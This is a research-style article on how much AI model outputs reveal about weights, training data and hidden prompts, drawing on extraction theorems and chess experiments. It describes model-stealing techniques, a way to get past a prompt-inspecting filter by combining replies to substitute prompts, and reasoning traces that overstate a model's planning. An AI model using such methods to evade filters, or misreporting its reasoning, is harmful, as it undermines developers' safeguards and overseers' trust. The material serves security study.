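# What an AI model's outputs reveal about the process that produced them, and how a secure data center limits what an adversary can learn

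## The question, what an adversary might want to know, and the kinds of access

Before an AI chatbot prints a sentence, a company has gathered text, trained a model on it, written instructions that users never see, and run a calculation over billions of numbers. Companies keep much of this process secret. Rival firms, states, criminals and curious users may all want to uncover it, and in computer security anyone who tries is called an adversary. How much an adversary can learn depends partly on what the outputs reveal and partly on where the model runs, since a laptop or drone is easier to steal than a server in a guarded data center.

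Suppose an army runs the same language model on servers in a data center and on a laptop in a truck. An officer asks each copy whether a certain bridge will bear forty tons, and each answers no, with two sentences of reasons. An adversary who has broken into the officer's account on the data-center service has the question, the answer and a rough idea of how long the answer took. They can ask more questions until somebody closes the account. An adversary who captures the laptop also has the question and answer and, unless encryption prevents it, the file of numbers that makes up the model, the army's standing instructions to it, and any logs the laptop kept. The army can't cut off this adversary's access by closing an account.

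Something close to the laptop case happened in Ukraine in July 2026, with an image-recognition system in place of a language model. A Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators launched the drone toward the station and software on board chose the final aim point. Air defenders saw about six aircraft and picked up no radio traffic. Meduza's summary of the *NYT* investigation (2026) adds that the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator. This evidence suggested that no human was steering, but it revealed little about how the software chose the aim point.

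Investigators learned more from the computer inside the drone, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its makers had not encrypted it, so investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code naming the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Both accounts come from one newspaper, which relied largely on Ukrainian officials and examiners, though Nvidia confirmed the hardware from photographs. Neither account mentions investigators finding the training images or any record of how the Russian engineers trained the system.

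So here is the question. Do good decisions reveal so little about what produced them that guarding the machine guards most of the secret?

When many processes would arrive at the same correct answer, the answer alone can't show which one produced it. The product of 42 and 17 is 714 whether a child, a calculator or a printed table supplies it. But the claim that an adversary can learn little about a model's process from its decisions also depends on several assumptions. The first is that the adversary sees mostly good decisions, since mistakes may be more distinctive. The second is that the adversary sees too few decisions for faint clues to add up, and the third is that nothing leaks from the machine by another route. The last is that the process is what needs protecting, although many adversaries would be satisfied with a working copy of what the model can do.

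### From training data to an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for policymakers, gives the standard account of how this works. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better next time. The weights and the architecture (the plan of which units connect to which) together determine what the model computes.

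In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same survey, which also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. If that is right, the details of the training method are more useful to a rival than they were when progress came mainly from building bigger models.

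The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ation". Running a trained model to get an output is called inference, and for a language model it is a loop. The tokens so far go in, each layer transforms them into new sets of numbers (the activations), and out comes a score for every token the model could write next. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

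pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The bridge is", and their logits are 4 for "closed", 2 for "safe" and 1 for "old". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they flatten to about 63%, 23% and 14%, and at 0 the program always picks "closed". The program adds the token it picks to the text, then repeats the process for the next token.

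That last step discards a lot of information. The user sees "closed" but can't tell whether the model gave it a probability of 84% or 51%. Someone who can repeat the question can estimate the probability by counting how often "closed" appears, but it takes about 5,000 repetitions to pin down a probability of 84% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Even the exact probabilities don't reveal the exact logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

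Other components usually sit between the user and the model. Whoever builds a product on the model writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before the user's question. Filters may block some inputs and outputs. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering, and the provider may hide or shorten this trace.

### Five targets

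An adversary might be after any of these:

1. The weights and architecture. With both in hand, an adversary can run the model without the owner's help or permission.
2. The training data and training method. An adversary may want to know whether one particular person's record was in the data, or what share of the records had some sensitive attribute, or (if the adversary builds models too) which mixture of data and which algorithms the developer used.
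3. The hidden instructions and the private reasoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, notes that companies can regard their prompts as commercial secrets.
4. The model's abilities. Some adversaries want to know what the model can do and where it fails. Others want a model of their own that does the same things.
5. Other users' inputs. A lawyer pastes a draft contract into a chatbot, or a company connects its document store, and the text then sits in the same system that strangers are querying.

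The fifth target, other people's text, is unrelated to how the developer made the model. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still leak its customers' contracts. This text is on the list because the outputs those people receive depend partly on it, and because it passes through the same machines.

### Copying an ability and learning the process

The fourth target is separate from the first three because an adversary can copy an ability and learn almost nothing about how its first owner produced it. For example, a rival might collect a few hundred thousand of a model's answers on tax law and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. If the imitation works, the rival's model will give good tax advice, but the rival still won't know what the first company trained on, how large the original model is, or what instructions it was given.

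Citing work by Jagielski and colleagues, NIST makes a related distinction between exact extraction of a model from queries, which it describes as impossible, and a functionally equivalent model, which differs internally from the original but performs about as well at the task. Part of the reason is that renumbering the units in a layer, while keeping each unit's connections, may move every weight without changing any output. No quantity of outputs could therefore reveal which numbering the developer's model uses.

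An adversary can also know the process without having the model. An engineer who leaves a company with the full recipe in her head has no model until somebody pays for the training run.

Weights fall between the two. Someone who has them has the model's full ability and can observe every step of its computation, so they learn a good deal about how it works inside. But the weights are the result of training and don't include a list of the documents used or the experiments the developer tried and dropped. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, had no link to an operator, so everything its software needed to pick a target had to be on board. The trained model could presumably be recovered from the drone, but the training data didn't need to be there.

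How much this matters depends on what the adversary wants to do. A firm that wants a cheap competitor to today's product only needs to copy the model's abilities, while a firm that wants to build next year's model needs to know how this one was made. A defender may need only a fair idea of what the system recognises. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. Guarding the machine could therefore protect the process without protecting the abilities, so the claim needs to be assessed separately for each.

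### Levels of access

What an adversary can learn depends more on the material they hold than on who they are. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, defines access by the material an investigator can obtain, because the same party may hold different material in different incidents. An adversary's access can be defined the same way.

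An adversary with the least access sees only decisions made on inputs that someone else chose. Zaporizhzhia's air defenders were in this position while the drones were in the air. They could record what the drones did but could not test how the software would respond to a water tank.

Anyone with an account on a commercial service can run that kind of test. This is black-box access, in which the adversary can send inputs and see outputs but gets nothing else. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives Anthropic's models as an example. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) calls this the most restrictive setting for an adversary, but someone who can only watch, without choosing the inputs, is more restricted. Choosing the inputs helps because the adversary can ask the odd or borderline questions that different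 models answer differently. An API, the interface through which programs send queries, lets the adversary automate the questions and ask many more of them.

Along with the text, some APIs return the probability of each token in the answer, or of the few most likely candidates at each position. An adversary who has these probabilities doesn't need the 5,000 repetitions, and can use them to learn about the model's architecture as well as its confidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside testers could use the logarithms of these probabilities to work out a model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer.

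Being near the hardware gives an adversary another kind of access. A running computer gives off heat and radio noise, draws power, takes a measurable time to do its work and sends traffic over a network. Information that escapes in these ways comes through a side channel. NIST cites Batina and colleagues, who used electromagnetic emissions to recover simple neural networks, smaller than the models that run in a data center. Being near the hardware doesn't necessarily bring the earlier kinds of access, since a technician beside the server may have no account on the service.

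The last kind of access is possession of the weights, or white-box access. Anyone can get it for Llama and DeepSeek models, because their developers published the weights. Someone with the weights can run the model offline with no limit on queries, read the activations at every layer, and change the weights to see the effect.

Published work defines these labels inconsistently. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data. Charnock and colleagues use "white-box" for full access to the activations and gradients (the adjustments that training would make to the weights), plus the ability to train the model further. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a grey-box investigator has the logs and system prompts but not the weights.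 The captured army laptop from the bridge example would fall into different categories in different documents, so a result about "grey-box" attackers is hard to interpret without checking what those attackers had.

Walls, guards and encrypted memory can limit only the last two levels of access, nearness to the hardware and possession of the weights. A company that sells answers has to show them to its customers, and whether it also shows probabilities is a product decision that doesn't depend on how secure the building is.

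## Theory: how much outputs can reveal about what produced them

An adversary can't learn more about a model from any number of answers than the total information those answers contain, however clever the adversary is and however well they choose their questions.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. If a model has 131,072 (2¹⁷) possible tokens, 17 yes-or-no choices single out one token, so each token can carry at most 17 bits and a 1,000-token answer can carry at most 17,000. Real vocabularies are about this size. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 151,936 tokens for one Qwen3 model and 128,256 for one Llama model, or about 17 bits per token for both.

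If the model has a trillion 8-bit weights, they hold 8 trillion bits. An adversary would therefore need at least about 470 million answers to determine every weight. At one answer a second, that would take about 15 years.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. A 1,000-token answer is one of at most 2 to the power of 17,000 possible texts, so it can sort the possible models into at most that many groups. There are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible settings of the weights, and one answer leaves nearly all of the uncertainty in place. In symbols, if W is the weights, Y₁ to Yₙ are the tokens the adversary sees and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

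I(W; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ n log₂ V

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which the tokens reduce the adversary's uncertainty about the weights. Basing each question on the previous answers doesn't raise the limit.

Ordinary text carries well under 17 bits per token, because a token carries that much only if the adversary had no idea which one was coming. In the bridge example, the program's draw from "closed", "safe" and "old" carries about 0.76 bits on average, because "closed" is so likely. An adversary who already knew the probabilities would learn nothing about the weights from the draw, since all 0.76 bits would be about the program's random choice.

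An API's outputs can carry far more information if they include the model's scores. If the API returns a 16-bit logit for every possible token, each position carries up to 2.1 million bits, and about 3,800 answers of 1,000 tokens could hold as many bits as the weights do. At one answer a second, collecting them would take roughly an hour. The number of answers needed is higher in practice, because the last layer computes all 131,072 logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so most of those bits are redundant. Researchers have used this redundancy to recover the last layer.

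Even without the scores, the 470 million figure overstates the protection. It applies to someone who starts from nothing and wants every weight exactly, which describes few adversaries. Many secrets are short. A system prompt of 500 tokens holds at most 8,500 bits, which would fit in half of one long answer, and whether a particular patient's record was in the training data is a single bit.

An adversary may also already have most of the model's bits. Developers often make a model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it a little further. If the existing model is public, only the difference between the two models is secret.

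An approximate copy may be enough for an adversary. Nie and colleagues took Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion weights, and trained it on grade-school math problems until its score on a math test rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. To imitate an adversary, they then trained a student, starting from the original model, on 2,000 of the improved model's worked answers. The student scored 43.0%, which is 96% of the gain. Even if every answer had been 512 tokens long, the whole set would have held at most 18 million bits. That is less than 0.2% of the nearly 10 billion bits in the weights, at 16 bits each, that the counting argument would require for an exact copy from scratch. The copying was easier than it would be for most rivals because the student and teacher started out identical.

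### Many models behind one behavior

Unlimited answers wouldn't determine the weights either. Renumbering the units in a layer leaves every output the same, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many other changes that do too. For example, a common type of unit passes on its weighted input if that is positive and otherwise passes on zero. If the weight is 3 on the way in and 2 on the way out, an input of 1 produces 6. Weights of 6 and 1 also produce 6, and the two versions agree for every other input. Multiplying the incoming weight by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many settings compute the same thing.

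Different weights can also produce the same outputs in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers compute scores that determine how much each token draws on the others, and these scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. An engineer could multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other without affecting the model's outputs.

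These symmetries rule out exact recovery, but they hide almost nothing an adversary wants, since each of the equivalent settings works as a perfect copy of the model. They also hide little information compared with what the weights contain. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, and specifying one takes about 8,500 bits. If each unit has 1,000 inputs, the weights going into that layer hold 8 million bits, at 8 bits per weight.

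A complete record of a model's behavior would determine a good deal about its internals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites earlier theorems giving conditions under which a network's function determines its weights, apart from symmetries like these. It also shows that, barring certain degenerate cases, if two models behave identically, their final-layer activations match after an invertible affine transformation (some combination of stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting). So if a linear rule identifies French sentences from one model's final-layer activations, a corresponding rule will work on the other's. But this result covers only the final layer, and no adversary can check that two models agree on every possible input.

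Training history is harder to recover, because even the weights may not determine it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that must remove someone's data from a trained model and prove it did. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples. Adjustments of 2 and 4 move a weight by 3, and so do adjustments of 1 and 5. A dishonest company can therefore search for replacement batches that leave out the person's data but produce nearly the same steps, and present a false history that ends at the same weights.

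Thudi and colleagues showed that this trick, which they call forging, works on standard models and datasets. They concluded that nobody can formally prove that a model wasn't trained on particular data, even with a log of every training step. Outputs depend on the training data only through the weights, so someone who sees only the outputs can't rule out a forged history either.

Even when a second history is possible, it may be unlikely. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites work that found exact forging unrealistic, because small rounding errors grow over the course of training. It also proves, for linear regression and one-layer networks, that the set of data able to imitate a training step to within a tolerance ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, so requiring a match ten times closer leaves about a tenth as much suitable data. Forging is a serious obstacle to proving how a model was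 trained. It is a much smaller obstacle for a rival company, which needs only a good guess and can ignore histories that no sensible developer would have chosen.

### Goals and ways of planning

Some adversaries want to know what a system is trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; presented at NeurIPS 2018) proved that behavior alone can't reveal this, even to an observer who can already predict every action. Armstrong and Mindermann split whatever produces the behavior into a reward function, which scores how much the agent wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They had humans in mind, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

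Their small example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand takes the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his confident manner that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

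For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always do what the agent was seen to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Adding a few lines to a program for the behavior gives an agent that has no goals and just follows the program. Adding a few different lines gives an agent whose only goal is to do what the program does. Any explanation can also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, which describes an agent that wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Two minus signs hardly lengthen a program, so choosing the simplest explanation can't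 distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

They also argue that any sensible account of a human being's goals and biases is much longer than these empty ones. This part is a conjecture, and it is weaker because a sensible account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. The same construction works on physics, where one could "explain" the history of the universe with laws that list every event. Few people conclude that physicists should stop looking for simple laws. But the problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

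Further assumptions narrow the choice a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that anyone who saw Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards could probably tell whether she wanted love or money, although that inference relies on assumptions about how people behave. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a precise version of this for an agent that pursues its reward optimally apart from a known preference for varying its actions. If an observer sees the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant.

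Observing an agent in a single environment leaves much more about its reward undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that one number remains free for every state the agent can be in. For a robot whose only state is which of 100 rooms it occupies, the observer could choose 100 numbers at will and still match the robot's behavior. All of this depends on having roughly the right model of how the agent plans. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far behavior may depart from each standard model before the conclusions about reward go wrong.

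Reading a system's code can sometimes show which process produced its outputs. An engineer who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, as long as the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. Similarly, if people on the ground saw one of the Zaporizhzhia drones hit a truck next to a gas tank, the drone might have been looking for trucks, or it might have been looking for gas tanks and recognising them badly. The object names in the captured code could help decide between the two.

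None of this prevents someone from predicting or copying a system. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already do both without knowing the system's goal.

### Keys that outputs can hide

So far we have assumed that the adversary has unlimited computing power, but real adversaries have limited time, and cryptography relies on that. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and without the key nobody can efficiently tell its outputs from random numbers, even if they choose the inputs. Say the key and each output are 128 bits long. Two outputs almost certainly contain enough information to single out the key, so the counting bound doesn't rule out finding it. But trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but cryptographers believe they do because decades of attempts to break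 the best candidates have failed.

A large enough neural network can compute a pseudorandom function, since a network can imitate any circuit of logic gates. If these functions exist, no efficient method can copy every network from its outputs, let alone recover the weights. Someone who holds the network may be able to read the function's secret key out of it, unless its owner has used program obfuscation, rewriting the program to conceal how it works. This result has little bearing on chatbots, because developers train them to continue human text and customers wouldn't use one whose answers looked random.

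A simpler puzzle, called noisy parity, is more relevant here and shows how much the kind of access matters. In a row of 100 switches, some belong to a secret group. Each example gives a random setting of all the switches and reports whether the number of secret switches turned on is odd or even, but one report in ten is wrong. If every report were right, ordinary algebra would recover the group from little more than 100 examples. With the errors, computer scientists believe the problem becomes intractable as the row gets longer.

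An adversary who can set the switches can turn on one at a time, ask fifteen times for each, and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, 1,500 questions reveal the whole group, with well under a 1% chance of any mistake. An account therefore lets an adversary find in an afternoon a group they could not find just by watching.

### Models that queries can copy

Even very simple language models can contain a noisy parity problem, so theorems about copying language models usually let the adversary query the model. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024), the adversary chooses the beginning of a text for each query and receives one random continuation, but no probabilities.

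Their theorem covers models of low rank. A model's rank is defined using a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The rank, S, is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by adding and subtracting multiples. For example, a letter-writing program might switch at random between a formal mode and a chatty one, with the current mode alone determining what it writes next. However long the beginning of a letter is, it helps predict the rest only by showing how likely each mode is now, so the rank is at most 2. Programs of this kind are called hidden Markov models, and they go back to Claude Shannon's work on language in 1951.

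Liu and Moitra proved that an adversary can copy any such model by asking it questions. The number of questions and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy, but both could still be enormous with a vocabulary above 100,000. For each length, the algorithm finds a small set of beginnings that can represent all the others. It estimates how likely each token is to come next after each of these beginnings, and how to express each beginning plus one more token in terms of the set for the next length. Without correction, small errors would multiply with every token, so the algorithm solves an optimization problem at each step to pull the running estimate back toward a valid set of probabilities. The finished copy works without further questions to the original.

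Hidden Markov models are too crude to write meaningful text, but real language models also seem to have approximately low rank when the table holds logits instead of probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) tested a range of open models with up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, keeping only a sample of the possible next tokens so that the table would fit in memory. Low-rank tables approximated the real ones well. In one test on OLMo-7b, a model with 7 billion weights, the quality of the approximation followed much the same curve when the table was up to sixteen times smaller. The low-rank pattern was missing at the start of training and appeared early in pre-training, so the architecture alone doesn't account for it.

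They also used it to continue a prompt without sending that prompt to the model. They wrote the prompt's row as a combination of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, sent the model only those prompts, and combined the replies. The continuations were coherent. An adversary might use the same method to get past a filter that inspects prompts.

In December, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved a related theorem in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They assume a more permissive API that accepts any sequence of tokens and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. If a table of rank d matches the model's logits closely enough on average, a polynomial-time algorithm can use this API to produce a program that generates texts with nearly the same probabilities as the model does.

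The proof needs the approximation error to fall at least as fast as 1/d^C as the rank d rises, for some large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, a smaller relative of OLMo-7b, Golowich and colleagues measured a fall of about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high, compared with about 1.4 times if C were 2. They acknowledge the gap but still think low logit rank is a reasonable description of modern models. They may be right, but the guarantee doesn't yet cover OLMo2-1b. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn something from TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences, including one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

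Even if someone closes the gap, the adversary will get a copy of the model's behavior, but not its weights or layers. Golowich and colleagues show that a model of exact logit rank d behaves like a far simpler machine, which keeps a list of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token.

### When the API shows only the top scores

Commercial APIs rarely return as much information as the December theorem requires. They typically return scores for only the top K tokens, where K is 5 or 20, according to Nie and colleagues. How much this hides depends on the kind of score.

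Raw logits leave a great deal open. Let the API reveal only the top two logits after "The bridge is": 4 for "closed" and 2 for "safe". The other 131,070 tokens could each have any logit up to 2. If they are all far below it, "closed" has a probability of 88%. If they are all exactly 2, they take nearly all the probability between them and "closed" is left with less than 0.01%. Nie and colleagues give the exact size of this ambiguity:

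U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest logit shown, and Z is the sum of e^z over the logits z that are shown. U is the largest possible distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two sets of probabilities that both fit what the adversary saw. In the bridge example, U is 0.9999.

If the API returns true probabilities, most of the ambiguity disappears. An adversary who sees 84.4% for "closed" and 11.4% for "safe" knows that the hidden tokens share the remaining 4.2%, but not how it is divided among them. Nie and colleagues measured an average ambiguity of 0.908 for raw logits and 0.176 for true probabilities on their math model, with K at 20. Revealing 100 raw logits lowered the average for raw logits only to 0.809.

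These are worst cases for a single position, and adversaries have ways to do better. Someone who knows which public model the developer started from can assume that fine-tuning didn't raise any hidden logit by much. If the increase is limited to 1, the ambiguity at K = 20 falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But the heavy fine-tuning in this experiment often exceeded such limits, and exceeded even a limit of 5 at 21% of positions. Patterns across positions, like the low rank that Golowich and colleagues found, might also let an adversary infer what a single position doesn't reveal.

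Nie and colleagues then tested how much of the math skill a student could learn from the teacher's scores alone. They gave the student the scores at each position in the math questions, but none of the teacher's worked answers. The top scores recovered 12% of the gain and the full set of logits recovered 56%, compared with 96% from worked answers. They think a student has to see the reasoning step by step to learn math. With a model fine-tuned to write code, the top scores recovered 46% of the gain and the full logits 44%, and complete answers again brought the student up to the teacher's level. All of these students had the same size and starting point as the teacher, so the percentages may be lower for a rival who has to build on a different model.

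## Experiments with chess: what moves reveal about the player

In chess, researchers can copy a player from its judgments and then check whether the copy works the same way, because the code of the strongest programs is public. One of them, Stockfish, chooses its moves by searching. It tries a move, the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, skipping lines that can't affect its choice, and scores the positions it reaches with a small neural network. Its opponent sees only the move it chooses. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move carries at most about 5 bits of information, compared with about 17 for a language model's token.

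### Copying Stockfish without the search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of Stockfish's skill a network could learn without searching. They took 10 million games people had played on Lichess, a free chess site, and ran Stockfish 16 for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

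They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score, without working through any line of replies. The largest network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8% with the same time limit it had when it supplied the scores. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain the network's results.

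Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. The largest network reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while the Stockfish engine that had supplied the scores reached 2713. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about one point in every twelve games against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's two ratings differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish the network's occasional blunders more severely.

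The network's play also showed that it worked differently from Stockfish, the engine it copied. Stockfish distinguishes a forced checkmate in three moves from one in five, but Ruoss and colleagues had recorded both as a 100% chance of winning, so the network could switch between two winning plans without completing either. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network gave all of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, so the network's ratings slightly reflect Stockfish's choices. Chess masters who reviewed the games found the network more aggressive than Stockfish and more willing to sacrifice pieces.

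So Stockfish's scores were enough to transfer much of its skill to the network, but not its method. The network's owner would have a strong player but no record of which lines Stockfish examined or skipped.

An opponent would have much less to learn from, because they see only the moves Stockfish plays, while the scores also cover every move it rejected. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network on Stockfish's best moves alone. It was about 250 points weaker than a network of the same size trained on scores, when each had 40 million training examples. They suspect that it did worse because a best move contains less information than a score. Even this weaker network needed 40 million moves, which is about a million games' worth if a player makes 40 moves a game.

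A player's rating reveals little about its training. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, learned by playing against itself, without scores from Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues entered Leela's move-choosing network, without its usual search, in a tournament where it was rated 2292 and their own network 2299. Leela's network solved fewer of the puzzles, at 88.6%, but someone who had never seen either network would struggle to infer from that difference how each was trained.

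Other researchers have since trained stronger networks that play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a newer Leela design. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms their networks at a similar size with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 as the teacher for another such network.

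### Moves and the thinking behind them

A program that does no search may still contain a network that looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported this for Leela's move-choosing network. The researchers changed a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations into the network's calculation for the original position, one square at a time. Copying them at the squares where later moves of the winning line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though this varied a lot between positions. The copy of Stockfish may do something similar, so "without search" safely describes only the program around the network.

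An opponent who judged Leela's network only by its moves could easily reach the wrong conclusion about what it had calculated. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. It identifies 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have played the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but played a different move after the final one. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97% of these puzzles, another part of the network, which estimates who is winning, gave the position after the winning move the higher rating.

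Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the activations to weaken the network's preference for safe play, and it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. An opponent who watched it miss a checkmate would probably think it had overlooked it, because even a distinctive mistake doesn't necessarily show what caused it.

Researchers can still infer something about a player's thinking from moves if they assume enough about how the player thinks. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) assumes that a player runs an algorithm that can stop at any time and give its best answer so far, and estimates from the moves how long the algorithm ran. In chess, these estimates were a meaningful measure of human skill. But they measure thinking time only if the assumed algorithm is roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with inferring goals.

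Moves can also show that a model's written reasoning is misleading. When a language model plays chess, its reasoning trace may list the lines of play it is considering. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) extracted these lines and tested how well they predicted the moves. The models wrote out deeper lines but did not act on them, so someone who had only the traces would have overestimated how far ahead the models planned.

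### Recognizing a player

Identifying who made a set of moves is much easier. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same person produced similar lists. To identify an unknown player, they averaged the lists from 100 of the player's games and looked for the closest match among 2,844 candidates, each represented by 100 other games. They gave the network only the moves from the fifteenth onward, because many people play memorized openings. The method picked the right person 86% of the time for players the network had not trained on, while a random guess would be right about once in 2,844 attempts.

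With the openings included, accuracy rose to 98%. But a simple method that compared five opening moves got 93%, so much of what identifies a player may be habit. A player could therefore try to stay anonymous by changing openings. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split one person's games by whether that person opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets were on average as far apart as the games of two different people.

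The network did worse on top players, identifying 31% of them from a pool of 2,157 when the openings were excluded. This may be because very strong players choose similar moves, which would support the idea that good decisions reveal little about who or what made them. It may also be because the network had trained on amateurs, and many of the top players' games were faster and came from another site. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which builds models of individual grandmasters, also says that this kind of identification breaks down on their games.

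Methods for identifying ordinary players have improved. McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player 54% of the time among 41,184 candidates, without using opening moves. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 candidates, using 100 games from the unknown player. Part of the gain probably comes from opening moves, since the earlier results used for comparison in that paper include them.

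Omi and colleagues' model can pick one person out of 47,864, but it correctly predicts only 59% of players' moves. A general model that ignores who is playing predicts 54.4%. Identification needs little information from each move because it combines evidence from many moves. Choosing among 47,864 people takes about 15.5 bits, and 100 games contain about 4,000 of a player's moves, so each move has to contribute only about 0.004 bits on average.

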